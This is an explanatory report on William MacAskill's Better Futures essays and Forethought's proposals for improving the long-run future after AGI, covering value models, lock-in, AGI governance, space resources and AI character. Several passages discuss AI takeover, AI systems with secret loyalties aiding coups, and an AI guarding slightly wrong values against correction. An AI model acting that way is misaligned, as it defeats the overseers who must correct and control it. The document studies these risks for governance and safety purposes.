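# Will MacAskill's "How to Make the Future Better": proposals for improving the long-run future after AGI

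## The argument behind the essay: surviving and flourishing

*How to Make the Future Better* (2025) is an essay by the moral philosopher William MacAskill about what people could do now to improve the long-run future if humanity survives. It is the last of five main essays in *Better Futures*, a series the research group Forethought released on August 3, 2025. MacAskill wrote the series' introduction and its fourth and fifth essays alone, the second and third with Fin Moorhouse, and a technical supplement with Philip Trammell. According to Forethought's profile of him, he also wrote *What We Owe The Future* and cofounded several organizations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism. Forethought is a small Oxford nonprofit that runs on private donations. According to its *About us* page, it studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. MacAskill, who previously taught philosophy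 at Oxford, started it in mid-2024 with Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar, and the four introduced it in a launch post, *Forethought*.

The fifth essay is a list of proposals. In the earlier essays, MacAskill and his coauthors give the reasons for wanting such a list. They argue that humanity could survive every catastrophe and the future could still lose most of its value, and that people alive today can do something about it.

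### The 36-to-1 calculation

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) splits the value of the future into two quantities. Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a near-total loss of value, such as extinction or an AI takeover that leaves a future worth roughly nothing. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a loss, as a share of the value of the best future it could feasibly reach.

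Multiplying the two gives the expected value of the future. In the *Supplement* (2025), MacAskill and Trammell start by adding the chance of survival times the value given survival to the chance of non-survival times the value given non-survival. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, and they count an outcome as non-survival only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. This makes the second term nearly zero. They also assume that nobody today can change the odds of surviving later centuries, so those odds scale every option equally and can be left out, leaving S × F.

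Moorhouse and MacAskill define these percentages using gambles. The "best feasible" future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a future is worth 10% if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of that future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who finds that gamble clearly worse than a safe and pleasant future therefore rates the pleasant future above 10%. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that, on this definition, low estimates of F are not intuitively obvious. They add that hoping for a gamble to come about is different from having the right to take it on other people's behalf.

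MacAskill's example sets S at 80% and F at 10%, which makes the expected value 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Keeping S at 80% but raising F to 100% would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival, since 80% of 12.5% is also 10%.

The ratio depends heavily on the inputs, as the estimates that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable make plain:

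| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

In general the ratio is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), which equals 1 when S and F are both 50%. MacAskill's figures of 80% for S and 10% for F are illustrative, though he says they are close to his own views.

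The calculation also assumes complete success on each problem, which isn't realistic. It compares the scale of the two problems, not what a year of work or a million dollars would achieve on either. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival but that work on it is 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for research on keeping AI under control, but rules on the rights of AI systems or the ownership of other star systems need governments to agree, often against the interests of people now alive. New fields also take years to build, and MacAskill and Trammell accept that much of this work may not produce results if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, arrives within about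 three years. In favor of flourishing, they argue that a world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways, which makes saving it less valuable. They conclude that work on flourishing is at least "in the same ballpark" of priority as work on survival, a more modest claim than a ratio of 36 would suggest.

### Why one mistake could cost most of the value

The argument therefore depends on whether F really is low. In *No Easy Eutopia*, the second essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a rich, free world with a hundred billion happy people, no war, a restored natural environment and very little suffering. They then ask what could still be wrong with such a world, which many people would consider close to as good as things can get.

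Their toy model treats the value of the future as the product of its scores on N things that matter. Each score is between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and independent of the other scores. The average score is one half however many factors there are, but the expected value of the product is 2^-N, which halves with each new factor. With five factors, it is about 0.03. Three quarters of futures then score below 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. The expected value is only about 6.5% of the value of that 99.9th-percentile future.

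The two authors give a list of six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. Changing the 0.03 to 0.9 raises the product to about 0.64. Because value is a product, five good scores cannot make up for the bad one, whereas in a sum the bad score would lower the total by only about a sixth.

The treatment of digital minds could be such a factor. Future society may contain far more digital minds than biological people. If the law treats them as software that their owners may use as they please, most beings could be much worse off than they might have been, even if all human citizens are entirely content. But if digital minds get full voting rights, they could quickly become the majority and control how society is run. On views that give special importance to human values, this too could lose almost all of the future's value. Moorhouse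 and MacAskill find the same problem in deciding how large the population should be, whether to promote pleasure or achievement, and how to divide resources in space. There is often no cautious option that most moral views would accept.

The model illustrates how value could be fragile but doesn't show that it is. It doesn't establish how many factors there are. It also makes the strong assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to answer one of these questions well may well answer the others, which would raise the expected value. Moorhouse and MacAskill have another argument that relies less on the model. If value rises in proportion to the resources people devote to it, as on total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing), then a near-best future has to use almost all the resources within reach for whatever produces the most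 value, and few possible futures would do that.

### Three routes to a near-best future

People can hit a small target if they aim at it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether people will aim, and examine three ways that could happen.

One possibility is that most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. They would have to want whatever is in fact good, and to change course on learning that they had been wrong about it, which philosophers call wanting the good *de dicto*. Today's broad agreement is weak evidence that this will happen, because it concerns things like health and wealth that are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly, a life designed for maximum pleasure and a life designed to satisfy preferences may look nothing alike. Superintelligent advisers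 could correct errors of fact and logic, but people who start from different values and reflect in different ways might still reach very different views. Many also would not want to follow their advisers' moral conclusions.

The two authors support this point with a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, the correct view may seem so alien to most people that they would decline to act on it. If there are none, nothing would lead different people to the same view. Even two committed hedonists would need to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has yet had. The second half of the dilemma depends on the earlier claim that the target is small, because rough agreement would be enough to hit a large one.

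The route they find most promising needs only some people to converge on the right moral view, perhaps as few as one in a million, who then trade with everyone else. Suppose most people want an ordinary pleasant utopia and a minority wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each side would get almost everything it wanted. Such bargains fail when both sides want all the resources for incompatible uses. They also require power to be spread widely enough that the people with the right view can take part. Bargaining also makes extortion possible. A group that does not mind cruelty to animals could threaten it to extract concessions from a group that does. On many moral views, carrying out even a few such threats would destroy most of the value of the future.

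The last possibility is that society reaches a near-best future without anyone aiming for it, much as markets have made people richer without anyone intending it. Unless near-best futures are easy to reach in general, this would require self-interest to match the overall good closely, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it does. Self-interest gives people a reason to improve their own lives but not to create other good lives, and it may even lead them to create digital servants with a poor quality of life.

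In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill in effect put F below 1%. These arguments led him to raise his estimate to nearly 10%, which he revised to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. He did not derive these figures from a formula, and they strongly affect the first calculation. With survival at 80%, raising F from 1% to 10% cuts the ratio from 396 to 36.

### Whether anything done now would last

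A low F is worth worrying about only if people can change it. A common objection is that the effects of present actions wash out over very long periods, except for extinction, which is permanent. MacAskill replies in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that extinction is less of an exception than it looks. He thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would build a civilization in the hundreds of millions of years the Earth has left. He also gives about even odds that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the cosmos. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here. If the replacements were as good as humans in expectation, preventing extinction might be worth some 75% less than people usually suppose.

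MacAskill's point about AI takeover is stronger. An AI that disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilization. Anyone who wants to prevent this for the sake of the long run must judge that one kind of civilization would be better than another, which is the kind of judgment the objection is meant to rule out. Someone who doubts all such judgments can still hold the objection consistently, but must also give up the long-run case for preventing AI takeover.

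What MacAskill is looking for he calls persistent path-dependence. An event has this property if it meets three conditions:

- history could easily have gone another way;
- the effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, comparably to the effects of extinction;
- the effects predictably change the expected value of the future.

History offers few clear cases of rulers establishing an order that lasts, because rulers die, their heirs want different things, and rivals or inventions upset what they leave behind. MacAskill argues that AGI could remove these causes of change one after another. To preserve its institutions, a dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the army and police, and store copies of it in many places. The power could then reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted.

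People who stopped aging, or who copied their minds into computers, could hold office indefinitely. Those who preferred to die could design successors who shared their values. Rulers would not need secret police to control a population designed to approve of them. Zealots might even edit their own minds so that no evidence could change their beliefs.

Other developments would make such plans less likely to be disrupted. Once there was almost nothing left to discover, no new invention would overturn the existing order, and a single world power would have no competitors. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first could keep them for good.

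The decisive moment could also come well before these technologies. A government that can secure itself for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity." Overall, he expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. These mechanisms support the first two conditions better than the third, since a regime can be certain to last without anyone knowing whether it will be good.

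### Futures worse than nothing

In the product model, no factor can fall below 0, so the worst future it can represent is almost worthless. It can't represent a future that is worse than nothing, such as a galaxy full of suffering. MacAskill and Trammell state in the *Supplement* that they assume F is positive. This assumption matters because if F were −5%, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 100% would make things worse, lowering the expected value from −4% to −5%.

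In April 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum devoted a week to the series, and Moorhouse agreed to take questions (Tremlett, 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*). One reader objected that the series assumes a future that is good on balance. If people will be able to redesign themselves and their descendants, the reader argued, future humans will be so unlike us that we should expect the future to be neutral. Moorhouse granted in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that the series does not discuss negative futures. He said that neither he nor MacAskill considers them very unlikely or thinks they are worth ignoring, and that they had set them aside to make a more focused argument about improving good futures. He added that a future with "a tiny fraction of the best feasible value" should not be thought of as "barren", because its joy and freedom would be real and could dwarf all the good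 in history so far.

The reply describes the series' scope fairly. MacAskill had written in his introduction that he did not mean to oppose work on preventing astronomical suffering, which he counts as part of flourishing, and the discussion of threats in *Convergence and Compromise* allows for futures worse than extinction. But the reply does not fix the arithmetic. Allowing negative values would mean F could fall further, which would give more reason to care about what happens after survival. Allowing them would also weaken the case for survival itself, and for any proposal that works by making humanity more powerful.

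MacAskill himself thinks the argument's greatest weakness is tractability. He writes in the fifth essay that the case for this kind of work "stands or falls" with how compelling the concrete actions are. He adds that he has not vetted his list of actions deeply and expects many of the ideas on it to turn out misguided or even harmful.

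## Proposals on political power and the pace of AI development

MacAskill sorts the proposals in the Forethought essay into three groups. The first would keep humanity's options open by delaying events that could force civilization onto one path. The second would steer civilization toward a better path if such an event happens. The third, which he calls cross-cutting, would help with both, for example by improving decision-makers' judgment. He considers the proposals only for their effect on futures in which humanity survives, and he notes that some may conflict with efforts to ensure survival.

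The proposals about political power and the speed of AI development come from all three groups and often conflict. For example, a country far enough ahead to slow down safely may also be able to dominate everyone else.

### Preventing autocracy

MacAskill worries that democracies could turn autocratic, that existing autocracies could use AI to make themselves permanent, and that a single state could come to dominate the world.

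A coup normally needs soldiers and officials to carry it out, and it can fail if they refuse. MacAskill relies on an analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who describe three ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle. AI systems could be loyal to an individual leader rather than an institution. They could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. Or a small group could have sole access to AI with exceptional abilities in strategy, cyberwarfare or weapons development.

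The remedies combine rules and technical measures. Governments could require AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups, and companies could test their systems for hidden loyalties and limit even senior executives' access. Armed forces could buy AI from several providers, with more than one branch of government overseeing its use. These measures are better suited to preventing a sudden seizure of power than a slow decline in which elected leaders stop needing the public. To address the slow decline, MacAskill suggests research on checks and balances and wide access to superintelligent advisers. But good advice does not replace lost bargaining power, so citizens might understand how they were losing control and still be unable to stop it.

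MacAskill proposes countering regimes that are already autocratic with communication and planning tools that would work even under AI surveillance and censorship. The Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, according to Anthropic, an AI company that has Chinese competitors and supports export controls against them.

To stop autocracies from dominating the world, democracies could speed up their own AI development, protect their models from theft and restrict chip exports. MacAskill also suggests arguing against building huge American data centers in autocratic countries. A dominant democracy could itself turn autocratic once it no longer needed human labor for its economy or army, so he wants other democracies to have some leverage over the United States. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already supply essential parts of the chip industry,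 and new chip factories take a long time to build. Allies could increase their leverage by building data centers and factories for the most advanced chips. He accepts that such measures could also feed an arms race.

MacAskill's list includes catastrophes short of extinction, such as nuclear war or a severe pandemic, partly because they could destroy existing democracies. He thinks democracies are more common today than we should expect if history were run again.

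### Who would control a superintelligence

If an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI speeds up AI research, making progress much faster) is rapid and sustained, MacAskill thinks the project that builds superintelligence could turn into something like a world government. His argument has five steps:

1. The project has to align the superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in all domains.
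2. It must decide what to align it with, which means choosing a chain of command or writing a constitution for it.
3. The most obvious choice gives the project's governing board final authority, including when the constitution is unclear or needs changing.
4. Whoever controls the superintelligence may control the world, if only because its labor soon makes up more than 99% of the economy.
5. At some point, then, the project determines what happens to everyone else. It could hand power back, but that would be its own decision.

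The fourth step is the weakest because it requires AI progress to be fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one project, so that rivals cannot catch up or intervene. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), noting that other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they got access to the AI. They also think a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its own government could take it over first. But even a modest chance of one organization acquiring this much power is enough reason to think about its rules in advance.

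The essay recommends either a multilateral project or a national one with power widely distributed within the country. In their later note, MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies to both a single government and a project run by all countries. They argue that going from one ruler to a system representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. Using ratios is a reasonable way to measure the gain in moral diversity, because each new person probably adds less than the one before. But it doesn't address the objection that the billions of people left out could fairly make, that they had no say.

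### Intelsat and agreements that expire

MacAskill's model for a multilateral project is Intelsat, the organization that built the first global communications satellite network. The United States wanted a quick agreement, so it accepted interim terms that it would later have to renegotiate. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States held 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed a supermajority. Negotiations on definitive terms began in 1969, five years after the interim agreement, and those terms took effect in 1973. MacAskill believes that making the first agreement temporary helped persuade other countries to join.

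He set out a detailed version for AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders of "Intelsat for AGI" would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. The US would hold 52% of the equity and the votes, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, those that do not attack members or train frontier models without permission, and the project would sell the remaining 23%. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later.

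The US would hold 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what the AI's constitution may contain or when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The US could therefore block any major decision. The second requirement would protect the other founders, because any four of the nine could also block one. But MacAskill's draft treaty text requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that text, the US could pass a major decision with less than 15 percentage points of the vote from others, possibly countries that had bought their shares.

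The plan also has physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the US, and every founder's leadership would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained AI, and divide them among the founders. This partly answers a reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* who doubted that a multilateral project could stop its technology from spreading. The safeguards would still have to work against a member with access to the world's most capable AI.

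MacAskill's draft makes the whole arrangement temporary, with definitive terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. Interim terms are useful only if the weaker members still have some leverage when the definitive terms are negotiated. The comparison with Intelsat is weak here, because satellites didn't give the US the power to ignore its partners at that stage, and superintelligence might. An intelligence explosion could be over within five years.

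Getting the US to join would also be difficult. MacAskill suggests attracting it with shared costs, foreign talent and secure chip supplies, and he imagines other countries threatening to withhold chips or supply China if it refuses. He expects such pressure to work best if American leaders believe an intelligence explosion is coming. But he thinks they are more likely to see AI as a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet, which would give them less reason to share control.

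The plan also differs in emphasis from the essay, whose conclusion says that plans for a single project to build superintelligence look worse from a better-futures perspective. In January 2026, MacAskill tentatively favored a single international project with at least a short monopoly, though he worried about bureaucracy and concentrating more power than well-regulated private development would. A summary of an interview with him, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), describes the multilateral project mainly as a safer alternative to a US-only one. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this work as part of a line of research the group does not currently plan to continue.

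People who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build at all would reject the plan regardless of its voting rules. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that building it with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe, whoever builds it, and describes an international agreement to prohibit it. MacAskill's project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He would accept earlier AGI in return for more control over its development, including the ability to stop. If MIRI is right about present methods, that is a bad trade unless the project actually stops.

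MacAskill would apply temporary commitments more widely. Any major new law or institution could have a reauthorization clause, so that it expires after, say, 20 years unless people renew it. The deadline could also depend on how much computation AI systems have done, since an intelligence explosion could bring a vast amount of change within 20 calendar years. Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal to James Madison, arguing that constitutions and laws naturally expire after 19 years.

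Expiry dates carry their own risks, because every faction has a reason to prepare for a fight over renewal, and those who have gained power in the meantime may refuse to give it up. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) describes a case for making some binding agreements early. Before an intelligence explosion, nobody knows who will come out ahead, so the parties have reason to accept terms that benefit everyone, whereas afterward the winners can insist on terms that reflect their power. This suggests that countries could bind themselves early to share benefits and respect each other's sovereignty, while leaving questions that nobody yet understands, such as the rights of AI systems, open to revision.

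### Slowing the intelligence explosion

Slowing AI development would give people more time for all these decisions. The main obstacle is a prisoner's dilemma. The US and China might both prefer a slower pace, but each has a reason to speed up no matter what the other does. Progress could also become so fast that one country could break an agreement and get ahead before the other found out.

MacAskill replies that cooperation would be easier to sustain because the countries would face this choice repeatedly, spies would make cheating hard to hide, and each side could respond to it by speeding up too. He also thinks leaders in both countries would fear an economy that doubled every six months, since people already in power have the most to lose from a new world order.

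This reply works only if a country can detect cheating before it gives the cheater a decisive advantage, because after that the cheater has no reason to worry about the next round. The argument is therefore stronger for power stations and chip factories, which take time to build and are easy to see, than for software. MacAskill's example is a US pledge to limit new power generation each year, which China could match. He concedes that laws to slow software progress would be hard to enforce.

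He also imagines a deal in which China lets the US lead in exchange for a credible promise of shared power and benefits. For the US, he argues, a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. The expected share is the same in both cases, so the deal is attractive only to a government that cares more about avoiding total loss than about winning the last fifth, as most governments probably do.

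A country with a large lead might not need an agreement. It could stop and start development without losing its position, keep humans involved in AI research, and avoid pooling companies' chips, a step MacAskill thinks would roughly triple the computing power available for the biggest training runs. On October 30, 2026, Forethought published Avi Parrack's analysis of whether the US could slow down and still keep its lead over China. Parrack argues that the US seems able to, because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a few months' head start. A lead of a few months can disappear during a pause of the same length, but a country with far more chips can use them to catch up afterward. That advantage depends on export controls, however, and Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly by exploiting loopholes in them.

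AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies could also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to work from. If that is right, the US would lose less by acting first than the prisoner's dilemma suggests.

An article in Lawfare disputes that a safe lead is the best basis for restraint. When the US and China are close to parity, each has to consider that it could lose and be permanently dominated, so both should be less willing to race. A lead makes it easier for one country to slow down alone but gives it less reason to bargain. Parity could make an agreement more attractive, but a country that stopped without one would risk defeat. In either case, each country would still need to verify what the other is doing. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends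 that the US use its AI talks with China to prepare for this, but warns that any decision to slow AI progress could delay large economic benefits.

MacAskill's other options are a single multilateral project and regulation that is worth having anyway, such as mandatory safety tests for AI used in AI development. Granting AI systems rights could also slow development, because companies would have to pay them. Without an international agreement, such rules would mostly penalize the countries that adopted them. The January series also proposes that, once AI crosses agreed thresholds, the US pause frontier development for a month and convene other countries to draft treaties.

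Any plan that depends on a single leader or project makes autocracy more likely. MacAskill therefore prefers a leading country whose power is spread across several companies, a coalition of democracies that balance each other, or a fully global project. Each of these makes it harder to slow AI development. The leading country would need a strong regulator to stop its companies from racing each other, and the governments in a coalition or global project would have to agree on when to stop.

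### Pausing now or later

In April 2026, a reader of the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why MacAskill wanted a pause only after human-level AI, given how pessimistic he was about the value of the future. The reader argued that a pause now would give people time to work out how to make AI better at philosophy and to persuade companies to build AI that takes moral uncertainty seriously.

Davidson replied that a pause could be perhaps ten times more useful once AI was capable enough to help with these problems. He would prefer an international pause in two years to one now. He still supported efforts to bring a pause closer, and said his views were tentative.

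The reader asked why there could be only one pause, since an early one might set a precedent and build the institutions needed for another. Davidson agreed that this was possible, but worried that people would be less willing to pause again if the first pause produced nothing useful. He thought a pause soon after GPT-4's release would have produced almost nothing useful.

They also disagreed about what later AI would be good at. The reader expected it to progress more slowly in philosophy and long-term strategy, where training data is scarce and answers are hard to check quickly, and thought it might even make these fields worse by producing persuasive but bad arguments. Davidson replied that philosophy, unlike much of science, doesn't have to wait for experiments, and that AI had been fairly good at it so far. His case for waiting depends heavily on later AI being good at this kind of reasoning.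 If AI becomes much better at persuasion than at moral reasoning, people who pause later would have more powerful assistants but less reliable advice.

### Putting responsible people in charge

MacAskill also wants to give more influence to decision-makers who are competent, humble and cooperative. AI researchers can do this through their choice of employer, though they will lose most of that influence once AI automates their work. Investors, customers, journalists and voters have some influence too.

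He gives a mathematical reason to care about who decides, based on the series' product model. If one good decision-maker settles all the factors, the high scores come together. With five factors, the effect is large:

| Case | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Independent scores, averaging 0.5 | 1/32, or 0.031 |
| One average score raised by 0.1 | 0.0375 |
| All five average scores raised by 0.02 | 0.0380 |
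| All five average scores raised by 0.1 | 0.078 |
| One shared score for all five factors | 1/6, or 0.167 |

In this model, spreading a fixed improvement over five factors is barely better than putting it all into one. Better decision-makers are valuable because they could produce a larger total improvement, or because they make the factors' scores rise and fall together. If all five factors share a single score, the average on each is still 0.5, but the expected value is more than five times as high. The chance of an overall value above 0.9 rises from about one in ten million to about 2%.

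In this model, a single decision-maker therefore has a higher expected value, even if that decision-maker is somewhat worse. If the shared score were capped at 0.715, it would average only 0.36, but the expected value would still be about 1/32. MacAskill accepts this counterintuitive implication, which counts against his own proposals for dispersing power.

The comparison is biased toward the single ruler, however. It assumes that someone who is right about one issue is equally right about the others, and that a diverse society's decisions are independent of each other. People who share evidence and good advisers could all make better decisions without giving anyone sole control. The model also leaves out trade between groups with different values and cannot represent a ruler who creates a future worse than nothing.

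MacAskill gives several reasons for caution about seeking power for oneself or one's allies. People are more likely to succeed when others want the same thing. Someone who didn't know which position they would occupy would rather increase the total benefit than one person's share. Those who seek power may also misjudge who would use it responsibly, or behave worse than they expect once they have it. Finally, he argues that the most is at stake in scenarios where careful reflection would lead many people toward the right moral view, which makes it less important that any particular person's values win. He does not consider these reasons decisive, since abolitionists and suffragists also had to build influence.

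A reader of MacAskill's shorter summary of the essay questioned whether an AI-enabled dictator would have worse values than the average person. MacAskill had argued elsewhere that the struggle for power selects for traits such as sadism and ruthless manipulation. The reader replied that seizing power with AI might take less political maneuvering and more technical foresight, so past dictators may be a poor guide to future ones. The reader also doubted that public debate would keep producing moral progress in a world full of AI persuasion, even if power remained dispersed.

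The reply weakens the argument from character, which has no direct evidence for or against it. Combined with the product model, the reply could even make dictatorship look attractive, since a ruler with average values would do better than many independent decision-makers. But average values are a poor standard for a ruler nobody can remove. MacAskill also points out that a dictator with the wrong moral views would have no one left to trade with.

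## Proposals on space, AI values, AI rights and moral reflection

Even if power stays widely spread, governments and companies will have to settle questions that few people have thought about, such as who owns other star systems and whether an AI can own anything. MacAskill admits he does not have good answers to either. Most of his proposals would postpone such decisions or improve the people and systems that will make them.

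### Who gets the resources of space

The Forethought essay gives two reasons to care about space law now. First, a country or company that captured much of the sun's energy could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them, because the sun gives off at least a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Growing a billionfold takes about 30 doublings, or 15 years for an industry that doubles every six months. Second, almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and whoever claims them first may keep them for a very long time.

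The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate it. A 2015 American law lets US citizens and companies own and sell whatever they extract from asteroids and the Moon. MacAskill thinks the default rule could well be "seizers keepers," under which whoever takes resources first keeps them indefinitely.

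MacAskill would prefer to delay. Countries could ban the ownership of some kinds or quantities of space resources, or require multilateral approval before anyone claims them. These rules could be set to take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy has reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Officials who think rapid expansion into space is almost impossible would give up little by agreeing. He also suggests that new space laws allow travel beyond the solar system only by international agreement or for verified scientific purposes, an idea he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. He thinks an advocate could get such a clause accepted without much pushback. But a clause that passes because nobody cares about it may have no defenders when it starts to matter.

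MacAskill thinks the world probably won't delay settling space, so people will need a way to divide it up. They would have to decide whether everyone gets an equal share, whether future generations and digital people count, how much to leave as nature reserves, and whether owners may create beings that suffer terribly. He thinks settlement may begin only a few years after decision-makers realize it is coming. In the meantime, people could try to persuade the small community of space-law experts.

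A reader of the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* doubted that any of this would hold, arguing that a country with a decisive advantage could ignore a treaty and that governments or companies could override it later. Moorhouse agreed that nobody should expect binding treaties to hold, but said the main case for studying space does not depend on them. He argued that data centers in orbit could affect the course of AI development, that satellites help keep the peace, and that automated manufacturing could bring large-scale expansion within decades. He thought some policies could work without treaties, but did not think space governance should be effective altruism's next big cause. His concession about treaties weakens MacAskill's multilateral proposals more than his suggestion that the US set precedents through its own decisions.

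It might also be better to wait before writing the rules, since later negotiators with AI advisers could write better ones. But waiting is safe only if nobody gains an unchallengeable position first. If a large lunar or asteroid-mining industry came before AGI, the few people who controlled it could use the technological progress that followed AGI to entrench themselves. This is a good argument for early limits on grabbing resources, but not for deciding early who should ultimately own them.

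Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimate how large an advantage the first country to industrialize space could gain. By taking the best orbits and lunar sites, it could add about $49–73 billion to a rival's costs, which is only 5–7% of a project costing around $1 trillion. Force would be more effective. For roughly $150–390 billion, the leader could try to set up interceptors in orbit that destroy rockets as they launch. Rivals could respond by launching many rockets quickly, attacking the interceptors or threatening war on Earth. The three authors' overall probabilities are:

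| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Space reflects the existing balance of power on Earth | about 10% |
| The first mover gains a large lead that a well-resourced rival could still recover from | about 85% |
| The first mover gains complete domination | about 5% |

These are rough judgments, and the interceptor cost estimate is based on today's fixed launch sites. They suggest that an early lead in space is worth taking seriously, but that total domination is unlikely.

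The US is the country best placed to try. In Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), the speakers discuss why SpaceX could give the US around 99% of the world's launch capacity once the company's Starship rocket is flying. Parrack expects the US to build the ability to lock others out but refrain from using it. Salter's *The tragedy of the orbital commons* (2026) recounts that American officials acknowledged in September 2026 that the US already has weapons in orbit. With that much launch capacity, the US could impose conditions on most space activity without a treaty, though other countries would then depend on its restraint.

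So far U.S. policy favors expansion. On November 3, 2026, President Trump proclaimed the solar system and everything beyond it open to permanent settlement by Americans (Smith 2026, *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*). The proclamation provides no funding and gives no orders. It describes space as "the province of all humans," but Scott Pace, a former head of staff at the National Space Council, told Smith that the phrase does not legally make space a global commons.

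Rules would also be hard to enforce after settlement. If someone conquered a distant galaxy, its neighbors might not find out for millions of years. Forethought's *a nightwatchman on every probe* describes a solution that the AI Futures Project had mentioned earlier. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI with enough power to enforce a short universal code wherever the probe settled. The AI would prevent theft of others' resources, astronomical suffering and any attempt to destroy the universe, and it would stop any further probe from leaving without a copy of itself. The settlers would govern themselves in all other matters.

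The proposal has serious drawbacks. A bad code could last forever, a bug shared by every copy could endanger every colony at once, and the AI would need to watch at least the large industrial facilities. Its proponents say they would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the code. They would also consider delaying expansion until people had reflected on the rules and knew which dangers were physically possible. The delay would have to be enforced, because a fast probe launched without a nightwatchman might outrun any sent after it.

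### What an AI should want

Much of this would depend on the character of the AI systems. MacAskill distinguishes three main aims in AI safety. A value-aligned AI wants to do good. A corrigible AI lets humans correct it, so they can stop it from doing harm. A controlled AI cannot do harm even if it tries, for instance because other AI systems monitor it and report to people who can shut it down.

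He wants all three, but he thinks concern for flourishing makes value-alignment more important. If humans stay in charge, they will probably rely heavily on AI advice during an intelligence explosion. An AI adviser with good character could push back on a selfish plan and gently guide the user toward better aims. MacAskill compares this to how we would rather a president have advisers of good character than cronies and yes-men.

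Value-alignment could also make an AI takeover less bad. An AI that cared somewhat about people might take over without violence and leave them a flourishing, self-governing society on Earth while it used resources elsewhere. Its values would also affect whether it used those resources to make something worthless, torture simulations of its enemies, or build a civilization that was good on its own terms. MacAskill acknowledges that this second argument has limited force, because developers who failed badly enough to lose control of an AI would probably have failed to give it good values as well.

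MacAskill would ideally like AI to be morally uncertain and to want the good *de dicto*, meaning whatever is in fact good. His most interesting argument for this is that a method of moral reasoning is probably easier to get right than a set of final values. An AI with a slightly wrong method might notice and correct its mistakes, whereas an AI with slightly wrong values would be more likely to protect them. But this works only if the method is good enough for the AI to recognize the method's errors. If there are no objective moral truths, developers would also have to specify whose reflection the AI should follow, which brings back much of the problem of choosing its values.

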